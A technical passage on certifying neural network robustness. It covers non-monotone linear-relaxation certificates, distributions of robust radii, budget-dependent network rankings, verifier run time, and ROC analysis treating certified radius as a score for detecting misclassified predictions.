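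Wong and Kolter state that their certificate is also "monotone in ε". This holds if the verifier uses the best lower slope for every unstable ReLU, but they use the fixed rule u/(u − l), and with this rule it can fail. Consider a network with one input and the margin

$$m(x) = 0.355 - 0.6\,x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5),$$

with x = 0 as the input to verify. (A ReLU that is always active, such as ReLU(x + 10) − 10, can supply the linear term.) The margin is smallest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.055, so the prediction never changes and the input is robust at every budget that keeps the linear term active.

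The ReLU becomes unstable at ε = 0.5. From there on, the rule gives the lower slope α = (ε − 0.5)/(2ε), and the lower bound on the margin is

$$0.355 - \alpha - \varepsilon\,|2\alpha - 0.6|.$$

| ε | Lower slope | Lower bound on the margin | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.055 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.012 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.188 | −0.013 | no |
| 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.005 | yes |
| 1.25 | 0.300 | 0.055 | yes |
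| 1.4 | 0.321 | −0.026 | no |

The verifier succeeds up to a budget of about 0.65, fails from there to about 0.96, succeeds again up to about 1.35, and fails at every larger budget. The best slope for this margin is 0.3, because it makes the terms in x cancel. The rule does not depend on the margin, but its slope rises with the budget and passes through 0.3 at ε = 1.25. At ε = 0.8 the lower line is too flat. It allows the ReLU to output 0.056 at x = 0.8, where the real output is 0.3, which makes the relaxed margin negative. At ε = 1.2 the steeper line excludes that point. With the triangle relaxation or an optimized slope, the lower bound is 0.055 at every budget of 0.5 or more.

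The same failure affects Fast-Lin, which has the same slopes, and DeepZ. According to *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022), Wong and Kolter's choice gives the same bounds as DeepZ, as long as DeepZ keeps all its dimensions. If a verifier keeps each lower slope fixed as the budget grows, the bounds are monotone, because the relaxed region only gets larger. This is not guaranteed if the slopes depend on the budget.

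The certified radius a user finds can therefore depend on how the search proceeds. Bisection between 0 and 1.6 first tests 0.8, where certification fails, and ends at about 0.65. If the search instead starts between 0 and 2, it first tests 1.0, where certification succeeds, and ends at about 1.35. Both radii are sound, but the first is less than half the second.

Counting a proof at one budget as a proof at every smaller budget keeps the certified fraction from rising as the budget grows. This is valid because each smaller perturbation ball lies inside the larger one. An input's certified radius is then the largest budget at which any attempt succeeded. The rule also helps with complete verifiers that run under a time limit, which can find a proof at ε = 0.05 even if they ran out of time at 0.04.

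### How robust radii are distributed

The shape of the curve depends on how the radii vary from input to input. Bosman and colleagues measured this variation for robust radii, using complete verifiers instead of a relaxation. They tested 12 fully connected MNIST networks with plain training on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. After they excluded the images that each network misclassified, 2,301 network-image pairs remained. For each pair, they searched a grid of 200 budgets from 0.001 to 0.399, with up to an hour per query.

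Ordinary bisection must finish one query before choosing the next. Bosman and colleagues ran k queries in parallel, a method called k-binary search. With k = 2, the search tests two budgets that split the remaining range into three parts. If the verifier proves robustness at the larger budget, the search stops the unnecessary query at the smaller one. If the verifier finds a counterexample at the smaller budget, the search stops the query at the larger one. Compared with ordinary bisection, k = 2 reduced the average time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but increased the total processor time from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds.

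For all but 61 of the 2,301 combinations, the search narrowed the radius to one step of the grid. In the other 61, at least one query between the largest proved budget and the smallest budget with a counterexample ended in a time-out or another error. For these, Bosman and colleagues used the largest proved budget as the radius, which is never larger than the true radius.

They compared each network's radii with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius is normally distributed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest distance between two cumulative distributions, did not reject this fit for 11 of the 12 networks. However, with at most 100 radii in each sample, the test can miss moderate departures from the log-normal shape.

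If the logarithm of the radius has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of inputs that are robust at ε is

$$R(\varepsilon) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln \varepsilon - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Half the inputs are robust at the median radius, $e^{\mu}$. Suppose the median is 0.05 and σ is 0.5. The robust share is then 98% at ε = 0.018, 84% at 0.030, 50% at 0.050, 16% at 0.082 and 2% at 0.136. The curve is almost flat near zero, drops steeply just below the median, and has a long tail. Losing the first half of the inputs takes a much smaller increase in the budget than losing the second half.

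The formula has two unknowns, so measurements at two budgets would be enough to estimate the whole curve. It describes only correctly classified inputs, and multiplying it by the network's accuracy gives the share of all inputs that are both correct and robust. It also describes robust radii, not the radii that a relaxation certifies. Bosman and colleagues mention that J. Liu and colleagues had earlier used an incomplete verifier and found roughly normal distributions for some networks.

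Nobody knows why the radii would be log-normal. Bosman and colleagues point to evidence that the gradients of plainly trained networks are close to log-normal. This could matter because, where the small-budget formula applies, the radius is a margin divided by the size of a gradient. The logarithm of the radius is then the logarithm of the margin minus the logarithm of the gradient size, and it would be normal if those two were jointly normal. This can't be the full explanation, because many radii extend beyond the region where the network is affine.

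The log-normal fit is much less reliable for other networks. On test images, the test rejected the fit for seven of eight MNIST networks trained adversarially or with a related method, and for two convolutional MNIST networks with plain training. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the test did not reject the fit for seven of the nine adversarially trained networks to which the test applied. But for the five CIFAR-10 networks in this group, between 47% and 62% of the images had no usable result at any budget, so a good fit on the remaining images means little. Bosman and colleagues conclude that most distributions after adversarial training are not log-normal.

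The radii had similar distributions on training and test images, with no statistically significant difference for any of the 12 plainly trained networks. Which images had large radii depended partly on the network. The rank correlation of the radii between pairs of networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean that both networks ranked the images identically.

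### Curves that cross

A network is clearly more robust than another if its curve is higher at every budget, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget. Among the 12 MNIST networks of Bosman and colleagues, one was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images at ε = 0.012, while another, with 1,024 ReLUs per layer, was robust on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

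Risse and colleagues found the same with five CIFAR-10 networks that shared an architecture. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified with or without a PGD attack, so lower is better. The training of two of the networks rewarded large distances from each training image to the decision boundary and to the edge of its affine region.

| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
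|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Certified, with Wong and Kolter's method | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Large distances, plus adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Large distances in several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training gives the best result at 1/255 but the worst at 8/255, apart from plain training. All three budgets are within the usual range for CIFAR-10.

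Such reversals can happen any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers for which the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and the second is more robust at every budget in the other. For example, if one classifier has all its radii between ε and 2ε, and another has half its radii below ε and half above 2ε, the first is more robust by 50 percentage points at ε and less robust by 50 at 2ε. Risse and colleagues also checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 reported results for only one budget.

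The rankings of more recent networks also change with the budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks at ten budgets using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet networks moved by at least two. However, not every change affects the usual comparisons, since under ℓ∞ they observed only one pair whose order reversed at a budget above the standard one.

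Scionis and colleagues suggest ranking networks by the area under the whole curve. They divide each network's area by that of a hypothetical network whose attack distance on each image is the largest found for any network in the comparison. This avoids choosing a budget, but the result is still an average and, as they acknowledge, does not show whether a network is strong at small budgets or large ones. A user who cares about a particular range therefore needs the curve itself.

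As the budget grows, the certified fractions of two networks can diverge in the same way. *Cascading Robustness Verification* tested two MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, one trained with a semidefinite bound and the other with Wong and Kolter's method. A combination of linear and semidefinite verifiers certified 88% of the images for both networks at ε = 0.1. At 0.2, it certified 68% for the first network and 82% for the second, and at 0.25 it certified 36% and 78%. A reader who compared the networks only at 0.1 might conclude that they were equally robust.

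The certified fraction also depends on the verifier. At ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's verifier alone certified 42% of the images for the first network and 82% for the second, while the semidefinite verifier certified 88% for both. Le and Cao found large differences between random seeds, so a small gap between two curves may be due to the seed even when the verifier and training method are the same.

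### Run time and undecided inputs

Fast linear bounds tend to take longer to compute as the budget grows. One of the two main computations in Wong and Kolter's method is a separate pass through the rest of the network for each unstable ReLU, and larger budgets make more ReLUs unstable.

Complete verifiers are usually slowest when the budget is close to the robust radius. Far below the radius, few ReLUs are unstable and the bounds are tight, so the verifier proves robustness quickly. Far above it, counterexamples are plentiful and an attack soon finds one. Near the radius, the smallest margin is close to zero, so the verifier needs a very tight bound to prove robustness or has to find one of very few counterexamples. Bosman and colleagues attribute most of their time-outs to budgets in this range. A search for the radius can't avoid these budgets, because each step brings the tested budget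 closer to the radius.

Adversarial training left more queries unresolved. For one fully connected MNIST network, the share of test images with an unresolved query next to the radius rose from 5% after plain training to 35% after adversarial training with PGD, and there were about 59 times as many time-outs. For a larger GTSRB network trained with PGD, this share was 85%. The average gap between the largest proved budget and the smallest one with a counterexample was 0.029, or about seven brightness levels. For such a network, the proofs and counterexamples therefore give only lower and upper bounds on the robust fraction.

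Run time can also peak at intermediate budgets when a verifier combines several relaxations. *Cascading Robustness Verification* uses a fast linear method first and a semidefinite one only if the first fails. The semidefinite method takes about 35 minutes per rival class on a six-core processor, and an MNIST image has nine rival classes. At ε = 0.1, the linear method settles many images immediately. At about 0.15, it fails on more of them, and the average time rises because the semidefinite method must check these images against all nine classes. At 0.25, the average falls again because the verifier stops working on an image as soon as the proof fails for one class, which now happens early for many images.

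An image that the verifier fails to certify remains undecided. In one of the paper's examples, an attack showed that at most 48% of the images could be robust. The linear method certified 14% of the images. The semidefinite method certified 22%, a figure that is low partly because its solver did not converge on some images. Together they certified 36%, which left 12% undecided.

When a complete verifier has a fixed time limit, the images it leaves undecided are mostly those whose robust radius is close to the budget. The measured curve therefore tends to be least certain where it falls most steeply, because many images have radii close to the budget there.

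## Building an ROC curve by varying the budget

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but users mostly want to know whether the prediction is correct. Certificates would help with this if correct predictions tended to stay certified at larger budgets than wrong ones. Franco and colleagues test for this difference with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

An ordinary ROC curve shows how well a score, such as the level of a protein in the blood, separates two groups, such as sick and healthy people. A doctor picks a threshold and calls everyone at or above it sick. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of sick people at or above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy people at or above it. Both rates are 1 when the threshold is below everyone's level, and they fall to 0 as it rises above the highest level. The ROC curve plots the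 TPR against the FPR for all thresholds. If the protein has nothing to do with the disease, the two rates fall together and the curve stays near the diagonal. If every sick person has a higher level than every healthy one, the curve passes through the top left corner, where the TPR is 1 and the FPR is 0.

### Certificates as votes

Franco and colleagues treat a certificate as a vote that the prediction is correct. Correctly classified test inputs take the place of the sick people, misclassified inputs take the place of the healthy ones, and the budget serves as the threshold. At each ε, the verifier tries to certify the predicted class of every test input. The true labels then show how many of the certified inputs are correctly classified (CC) and how many are misclassified (CI). If C of the N test inputs are correctly classified and I are misclassified, there are four ratios:

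| | Correctly classified and certified | Misclassified and certified |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all test inputs | CCR = CC/N | CIR = CI/N |
| Share of the inputs in that group | TPR = CC/C | FPR = CI/I |

A "false positive" here is a wrong prediction with a valid certificate, so it does not indicate a verifier error. A "false negative" is a correct prediction without a certificate, whether or not the input is robust.

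At ε = 0 every prediction has a certificate, so the curve starts at (1, 1). As the budget grows, inputs lose their certificates and the curve moves down and to the left, until it reaches (0, 0) at a budget where the verifier certifies nothing. The curve lies above the diagonal if misclassified inputs lose their certificates at smaller budgets than correctly classified inputs do.

### An example with ten inputs

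Suppose a network classifies seven inputs correctly, with certified radii of 0.012, 0.010, 0.009, 0.007, 0.006, 0.004 and 0.002, and misclassifies three, with radii of 0.005, 0.003 and 0.001. Some of the points on the curve are:

| ε | CC | CI | TPR | FPR | CCR | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.0015 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.0035 | 6 | 1 | 6/7 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
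| 0.0055 | 5 | 0 | 5/7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.013 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 0.0035, the verifier certifies seven of the ten inputs, and the network classifies six of those seven correctly. Accuracy is therefore 86% on the certified inputs, compared with 70% on all ten.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes all budgets in one number. Here the curve consists of three strips, each 1/3 wide, with heights of 5/7, 6/7 and 1, so the AUC is 18/21 = 0.857. In general, the AUC is the chance that a random correct input has a larger certified radius than a random misclassified one, with ties counting half. Here the correct input has the larger radius in 18 of the 21 possible pairs (5 of the 7 with the misclassified input at 0.005, 6 of the 7 with the one at 0.003, and all 7 with the one at 0.001). An AUC of 0.5 means that the radius does not help tell the two groups apart.

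### The CCR–CIR plot

Franco and colleagues also plot CCR against CIR and call the result an ROC curve. This plot does not start at (1, 1). At ε = 0, the CIR equals the error rate and the CCR equals the accuracy, so the ten-input example starts at (0.3, 0.7). Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, show that ROC curves are exactly the nondecreasing curves in the unit square that connect (0, 0) and (1, 1). The CCR–CIR plot is therefore not an ROC curve, except in a rescaled sense. If a is the network's accuracy, then

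$$\mathrm{CCR} = a \cdot \mathrm{TPR}, \qquad \mathrm{CIR} = (1 - a) \cdot \mathrm{FPR},$$

so it is the ROC curve squeezed into a rectangle of height a and width 1 − a. The area under it is a(1 − a) times the AUC and has no meaning as a probability of correct ranking.

Unlike an ROC curve, the plot shows the certified fraction (the sum of a point's two coordinates) and the odds that a certified prediction is correct (their ratio, CCR/CIR). At ε = 0.0035 these odds are 6 to 1.

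The two plots can rank networks differently. Franco and colleagues compared two convolutional networks for traffic signs, one with plain training and an accuracy of 92.7%, the other with adversarial training and an accuracy of 90.8%. The plainly trained network has the higher curve for most of the CCR–CIR plot, and the adversarially trained one for most of the TPR–FPR plot. The first result partly reflects the difference in accuracy, which affects where each curve starts. (In the published figure, both plots have the axis labels CIR and CCR. The one with curves that reach the top right corner is the true ROC plot.)

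### The certified radius as a score

Sweeping the budget gives the same curve as using the certified radius as an ordinary score. A verifier certifies input i at ε exactly when its certified radius $r_i$ is at least ε, so

$$\mathrm{TPR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\#\{i \text{ correct} : r_i \ge \varepsilon\}}{C}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\#\{i \text{ misclassified} : r_i \ge \varepsilon\}}{I}.$$

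These are the rates for a score r with the threshold ε. (For verifiers that are not monotone in ε, a proof at one budget must also count for all smaller ones.)

This equivalence greatly reduces the computation required. In a later experiment, Franco and colleagues used 4,000 equally spaced budgets between 0 and 0.2. On their largest network, with 31,360 neurons, checking 1,000 images at a single budget took about 20 minutes, so checking them at all 4,000 budgets would take about 56 days. Bisection can find each image's radius on the same grid with 12 checks, because 2¹² = 4,096, which would take about four hours for all 1,000 images. Sorting the radii then gives the whole curve. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* includes such a search for each image, so its output contains everything needed to draw the curve except the true labels.

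The equivalence also means that only the order of the radii affects the curve. Gneiting and Vogel note that any strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves its ROC curve unchanged. Suppose a looser verifier halves every radius in the ten-input example. At ε = 0.0035 it certifies four inputs instead of seven, but the AUC is still 0.857, because the curve has the same points, each reached at half the original budget.

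In practice, a relaxation does not shrink all radii by the same factor. On two small MNIST networks, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* reports average radii from Fast-Lin that are 2.5 and 3 times smaller than the exact ones. These averages alone do not show whether the order of the inputs by radius changed. If the relaxation shrinks the radii of some correct inputs more than those of misclassified inputs with similar robust radii, the AUC falls. The opposite pattern would raise it, so a tighter verifier does not always give a higher AUC.

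Training can also change the radii without improving the ranking. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) used robust radii estimated with attacks to detect misclassified images. Adversarial training raised the median radius from 0.0009 to 0.0033 for correct images and from 0.0002 to 0.0005 for misclassified ones, but the AUC barely changed, from 0.829 to 0.825. They treat misclassified inputs as the positive group, so their TPR is the share of misclassified inputs the detector rejects. This choice reflects the ROC curve across the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which leaves the area under it unchanged.

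### Comparing networks with different accuracy

The AUC does not depend directly on how many predictions are wrong, so it can mislead when networks differ in accuracy. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that each classifier has its own set of errors, and that a worse classifier may get a higher AUC by making extra errors that are easy to detect.

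In the ten-input example, suppose a second network has the same radii but also misclassifies the input with radius 0.002. Its accuracy is 60% instead of 70%, but its AUC is higher, at 23/24 ≈ 0.958. The higher AUC doesn't help a user, because at every budget above 0.002 the verifier certifies the same inputs for both networks, with the same number of errors among them.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a measure that takes accuracy into account. Selective classification is the general name for systems that accept some predictions and reject others. Applied to certificates, their measure is the average CIR over all certified fractions from 0 to 1, and it equals

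$$(1 - \mathrm{AUC})\,a\,(1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2.$$

Lower values are better. The first network scores 0.075 and the second 0.09, so the more accurate network ranks better on this measure. Jaeger and colleagues had recommended averaging the error rate among accepted inputs instead. Traub and colleagues, who include Jaeger, found that this average gives too much weight to a few misclassified inputs with very high scores, and that it can improve even when accuracy and AUC both get worse.

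### From TPR and FPR to accuracy among certified inputs

A user who sees a certificate wants to know how likely the prediction is to be correct. The TPR answers the reverse question, how likely a correct prediction is to have a certificate. To get from one to the other, one needs the network's accuracy:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{certified}) = \frac{a \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{a \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1 - a) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

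A certificate multiplies the odds that a prediction is correct by TPR/FPR. At ε = 0.0035 in the example, this factor is (6/7)/(1/3) = 18/7, which raises the odds from 7:3 to 6:1. At the same point on the ROC curve, a network with 50% accuracy would have 72% accuracy among certified inputs, and one with 95% accuracy would have 98%.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) similarly argues that the two rates in an ROC curve are not relevant to choosing a treatment, because a doctor needs the probability of illness given the test result. The objection holds for the curve alone, but the missing information is easy to add. Gneiting and Vogel prove that an ROC curve, together with the separate distributions of score and outcome, determines their joint distribution. For certificates, this means reporting the network's accuracy and the certified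 fraction at each budget along with the curve.

An ROC curve is less reliable when applied to a new test set on which the network has a different accuracy. The formula is then correct only if the radii of correct inputs and the radii of misclassified inputs are each distributed as before. Harder images may well change these distributions as well as the accuracy.

### Choosing a budget

A system that uses certificates to decide which predictions to accept has to run at a particular budget. The best choice depends on what happens to the rejected inputs, which might go to a person or to a slower program. If accepting a wrong prediction costs 1 and rejecting any input costs c, the average cost per input is

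$$\mathrm{CIR}(\varepsilon) + c\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{CCR}(\varepsilon) - \mathrm{CIR}(\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

For the ten inputs, this gives:

| ε | Inputs rejected | Wrong predictions accepted | Cost per input if c = 0.25 | Cost per input if c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.0015 | 1 | 2 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| 0.0035 | 3 | 1 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| 0.0055 | 5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

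When a rejection counts much less than an error, the best budget is 0.0055, which removes all errors but also rejects two correct predictions. When a rejection counts three quarters as much as an error, the best budget is 0.0015.

Users often cannot assign a numerical penalty to an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives to a fixed penalty. A user can set a maximum error rate among accepted inputs and maximize the number of inputs accepted, or set a minimum share of inputs to accept and minimize the error rate. The second is simple with certified radii. To accept 90% of inputs, the user sets ε to the 10th percentile of the radii on a separate calibration set, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes for confidence scores in general. Choosing ε this way requires no labels, but measuring the resulting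 error rate does.

The calibration data should be separate from the test data, because which budget looks best on one sample depends partly on chance. For example, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, fits its combined confidence scores on 3,080 patients and evaluates them on 3,081 others and on patients from other hospitals.

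Separate data still leave the risk that a budget passes on the calibration set by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a method that limits this risk. The user chooses a maximum error rate α and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it, and lists the candidate budgets from large to small without looking at the calibration data. For each budget in turn, let n be the number of certified calibration inputs and k the number of these that are misclassified. The test computes how likely k or fewer errors would be if the true error rate were α:

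$$p = P\bigl(\mathrm{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le k\bigr).$$

If p is at most δ, the budget passes and the user tests the next smaller one. Testing stops at the first failure, and the user takes the smallest budget that passed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among certified inputs is then at most α, provided future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

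With α = 5% and δ = 10%, a budget needs at least 45 certified inputs with no errors to pass, or 77 with one error. The five correct predictions at ε = 0.0055 in the example would be far too few. Starting the list at a very large budget is a mistake, because the verifier certifies so few inputs there that the test fails immediately. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points and divide δ among them.

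### Ties, coarse grids and few misclassified inputs

*A Modified AUC for Training Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that an ROC curve for N test inputs has at most N + 1 different points. Sweeping the budget with a fixed step can miss some of these points when scores are close together, because inputs whose radii lie between the same two budgets become ties.

In the ten-input example, a sweep that tests only 0, 0.005 and 0.010 leaves four inputs tied at zero: two correct ones (0.004 and 0.002) and two misclassified ones (0.003 and 0.001). Four more tie at 0.005. With ties counting half, the AUC is 15.5/21 = 0.738 instead of 0.857. It would be 0.571 if ties counted as failures and 0.905 if they counted as successes. Counting ties as half is the usual convention, and it corresponds to connecting neighboring points on the curve with straight lines. Gneiting and Vogel justify these lines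 by noting that a user can reach any point on them by choosing at random between the two thresholds.

Ties at zero also occur without a grid, when a verifier cannot certify some inputs at any positive budget. If a sweep stops too early, all the inputs that still have certificates tie at the largest budget tested. Franco and colleagues avoided this by extending the range until the verifier certified nothing.

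They give the range of their 400 budgets as 0 to 0.2 in one place and 0 to 0.02 in another. Their plot of CCR and CIR against the budget ends at 0.013, so it would cover only 26 steps of the wider range but 260 of the narrower one. The narrower range seems more likely because its step of 0.00005 is the same as in their experiment with 4,000 budgets.

A finer grid does not help if the test set contains few misclassified inputs. If the misclassified input at 0.001 had a radius of 0.011 instead, the AUC in the example would drop from 0.857 to 0.571. For larger samples, *Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) gives a formula for the variance of the AUC. When the two groups differ greatly in size, the variance depends mostly on the smaller one. With many correct inputs and $I$ misclassified ones, the standard error is roughly $s/\sqrt{I}$, where $s$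 is the standard deviation, across misclassified inputs, of the share of correct inputs with larger radii.

Franco and colleagues' plainly trained convolutional network misclassifies about 350 of 4,800 test images, so if s were 0.2, its standard error would be about 0.01. A network with 99% accuracy makes only about ten errors on 1,000 images, so the standard error at the same s would be about 0.06, enough to hide most differences between two verifiers or training methods.

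## Whether certified predictions are more often correct

Franco and colleagues wanted to know whether certificates could help users of a deployed network, who don't know the true labels, decide which predictions to trust. They trained four small networks on ten classes of traffic signs from GTSRB, ran GPUPoly on 4,800 test images at 400 budgets, and drew ROC curves for the networks.

Two of the networks are fully connected, one with four layers and 210 neurons and the other with six layers and 610 neurons. The remaining two share a convolutional architecture with 4,852 neurons, but one had plain training and the other had adversarial training with PGD.

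### Ordinary test images

According to the paper's abstract, a modest budget reduces the number of misclassified inputs by about 75% and the number of correctly classified inputs by about 11%. This means that the verifier certifies about 25% of the misclassified inputs and 89% of the correctly classified ones, not that certification corrects any predictions.

The underlying figures are rounded. Of all test images, 90% have a correct prediction and 80% have one that is both correct and certified. Wrong predictions make up 8%, and wrong but certified ones 2%. Per 100 images, this gives:

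| | Correct | Misclassified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 90 | 8 | 92% |
| Certified | 80 | 2 | 98% |
| Not certified | 10 | 6 | 63% |

The certified fraction is 82%, so about 18% of the images have no certificate, although the table shows only 16 because the starting figures add up to 98. Of the 90 correct predictions, 80 are certified (TPR = 0.89), compared with 2 of the 8 incorrect ones (FPR = 0.25). A certificate therefore multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by about 3.6, from 11:1 to 40:1. Predictions without a certificate are still more likely to be right than wrong, and rejecting all of them would avoid six errors but lose ten correct predictions.

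At a perturbation budget of about 0.003, the plainly trained convolutional network classifies roughly 75% of the images correctly with a certificate and 1% incorrectly with a certificate. About 99% of the certified predictions are therefore correct, but a quarter of all images have no certificate. The fully connected networks do worse. When 2% of the images are misclassified but certified, only about 50% are correctly classified and certified, so nearly half have no certificate.

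A change of 0.003 is less than one brightness level, so it cannot turn one ordinary image file into another. A certificate at this budget therefore gives no protection against altered image files, and it is useful only because correct predictions are more likely to have one.

### Blurred, rotated and scaled images

Franco and colleagues then blurred, rotated or scaled the test images and computed new ROC curves, using ℓ∞ balls around the changed images. They picked the strength of the change at random for each image, with rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and scaling factors between 0.1 and 1. Each cell gives the AUC, multiplied by 100, followed by the accuracy in percent.

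| Network | Unchanged | Blurred | Rotated | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, adversarial | 87.7 / 90.8 | 82.4 / 85.7 | 77.2 / 71.9 | 54.4 / 38.6 |
| Convolutional, plain | 85.7 / 92.7 | 79.7 / 91.7 | 69.0 / 63.8 | 50.9 / 38.6 |
| Six layers, fully connected | 75.8 / 85.4 | 69.3 / 80.2 | 66.5 / 59.7 | 49.6 / 24.9 |
| Four layers, fully connected | 81.4 / 84.8 | 66.9 / 77.9 | 70.4 / 59.0 | 53.1 / 27.4 |

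On the unchanged images, a random correct input has a larger certified radius than a random misclassified one between 76% and 88% of the time (the AUC). After scaling, the AUCs are close to 50%, so certificates carry almost no information about correctness. If correct and misclassified images are certified at the same rate, accuracy among certified images equals accuracy among all images, 38.6% for the convolutional networks. A user who had chosen a budget on unchanged images and expected 98% accuracy would be badly misled. The AUC doesn't show whether the certified fraction also falls, which would limit how many wrong predictions the system accepts.

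AUC and accuracy generally fall together, as Franco and colleagues conclude, but there are clear exceptions. Blurring lowered the accuracy of the plainly trained convolutional network by only 1 point but its AUC by 6. The four-layer network had a lower AUC on blurred images than on rotated ones, although its accuracy was 19 points higher on the blurred images. Accuracy on the new images is therefore a poor guide to how well certificates will separate right from wrong predictions on them.

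The AUCs are also approximate, partly because the paper gives its largest budget as both 0.2 and 0.02. If it were 0.2, the budgets would be 0.0005 apart and many radii would tie.

### Certificates for rotation, shearing and scaling

A separate experiment used the same 1,000 test images, but the budget was a range of rotations, shears or scalings. The program DeepG fits linear constraints to a sample of the transformed images, then adjusts them so that they also hold for the transformations between the sampled ones. GPUPoly propagates the resulting convex set through the network. The tests covered rotations from ±0.1 to ±5 degrees, shears from ±0.01 to ±0.5 and scalings from ±0.01 to ±0.1. Building the convex sets took so long that only a few ranges of each kind could be tested, too few for a full ROC curve.

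Franco and colleagues report that the gap between CCR and CIR stayed fairly stable as small ranges grew, and that the verifier certified fewer images for shearing and scaling than for rotation. They consider the results similar to those for ℓ∞ budgets. But a stable gap is weak evidence that certificates indicate correctness. If a network has 90% accuracy and the verifier fails to certify 10% of the correctly classified images and 10% of the misclassified ones, the gap shrinks only from 80 to 72 points, even though certified predictions are no more likely to be correct than uncertified ones.

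### Where the misclassified inputs lie

Wong and Kolter saw signs of the same relationship in 2018. They sorted all MNIST test images by certified radius and colored the plot by the share of correct predictions. Misclassified images tended to have smaller radii after both standard and certified training.

"Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope" does not report an AUC, and its error rates are not enough to determine whether certified predictions are more often correct. For the network with certified training, they imply that 96% of correctly classified images have a certificate at ε = 0.1 (the TPR), but the share of misclassified images with a certificate (the FPR) is unknown. If every misclassified image had one, accuracy among the certified images would be 98.1%, slightly lower than the 98.2% for all images. If none did, it would be 100%.

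Studies that estimate distances with attacks found the same pattern on more networks. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used the DeepFool attack to estimate distances to the decision boundary throughout the training of fully connected and convolutional networks. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest decision boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. Misclassified images were much closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones after both standard and adversarial training. The published graphs cover MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

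In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Qin, Wang and colleagues used a different attack to sort the test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet into ten equal groups by ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary. Accuracy rose with distance on all three datasets. Predictions for images close to the boundary also varied more between five independently trained networks.

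Attacks and certificates both give smaller distances for misclassified images, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of either method. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking their distances with formal verification.

### Why a larger radius should mean fewer errors

A simple model shows why the two should be related. Suppose each input is a single number, and two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of x, so the robust radius is |x|. Its accuracy is 84% overall, but among inputs with radius r it is

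$$P(\text{correct} \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2r}}.$$

The probability that a prediction is correct is 50% at the boundary, 73% at a radius of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 98% at 2. It rises with the radius because misclassified inputs in this example are those on the wrong side of zero, and few inputs of either class are far on the wrong side.

Mickisch and colleagues propose another reason. The usual training loss penalizes wrong predictions, so each training step pushes the decision boundary toward the images that the network currently misclassifies. Most of the images misclassified at one point in training had also been misclassified shortly before, so the boundary keeps moving toward the same images. During adversarial training, the average distance from misclassified images to the boundary kept falling, while the average over all images stayed fairly stable. This explanation concerns training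 images, and it extends to test images only if they resemble the training images that the boundary is approaching.

The relationship fails when errors are systematic. Suppose that, in the model with two normal distributions, a random 5% of inputs actually belong to the opposite class. In practice, these might be signs of an unfamiliar design that look to the network exactly like another class. If p is the accuracy at radius r without this change, it becomes

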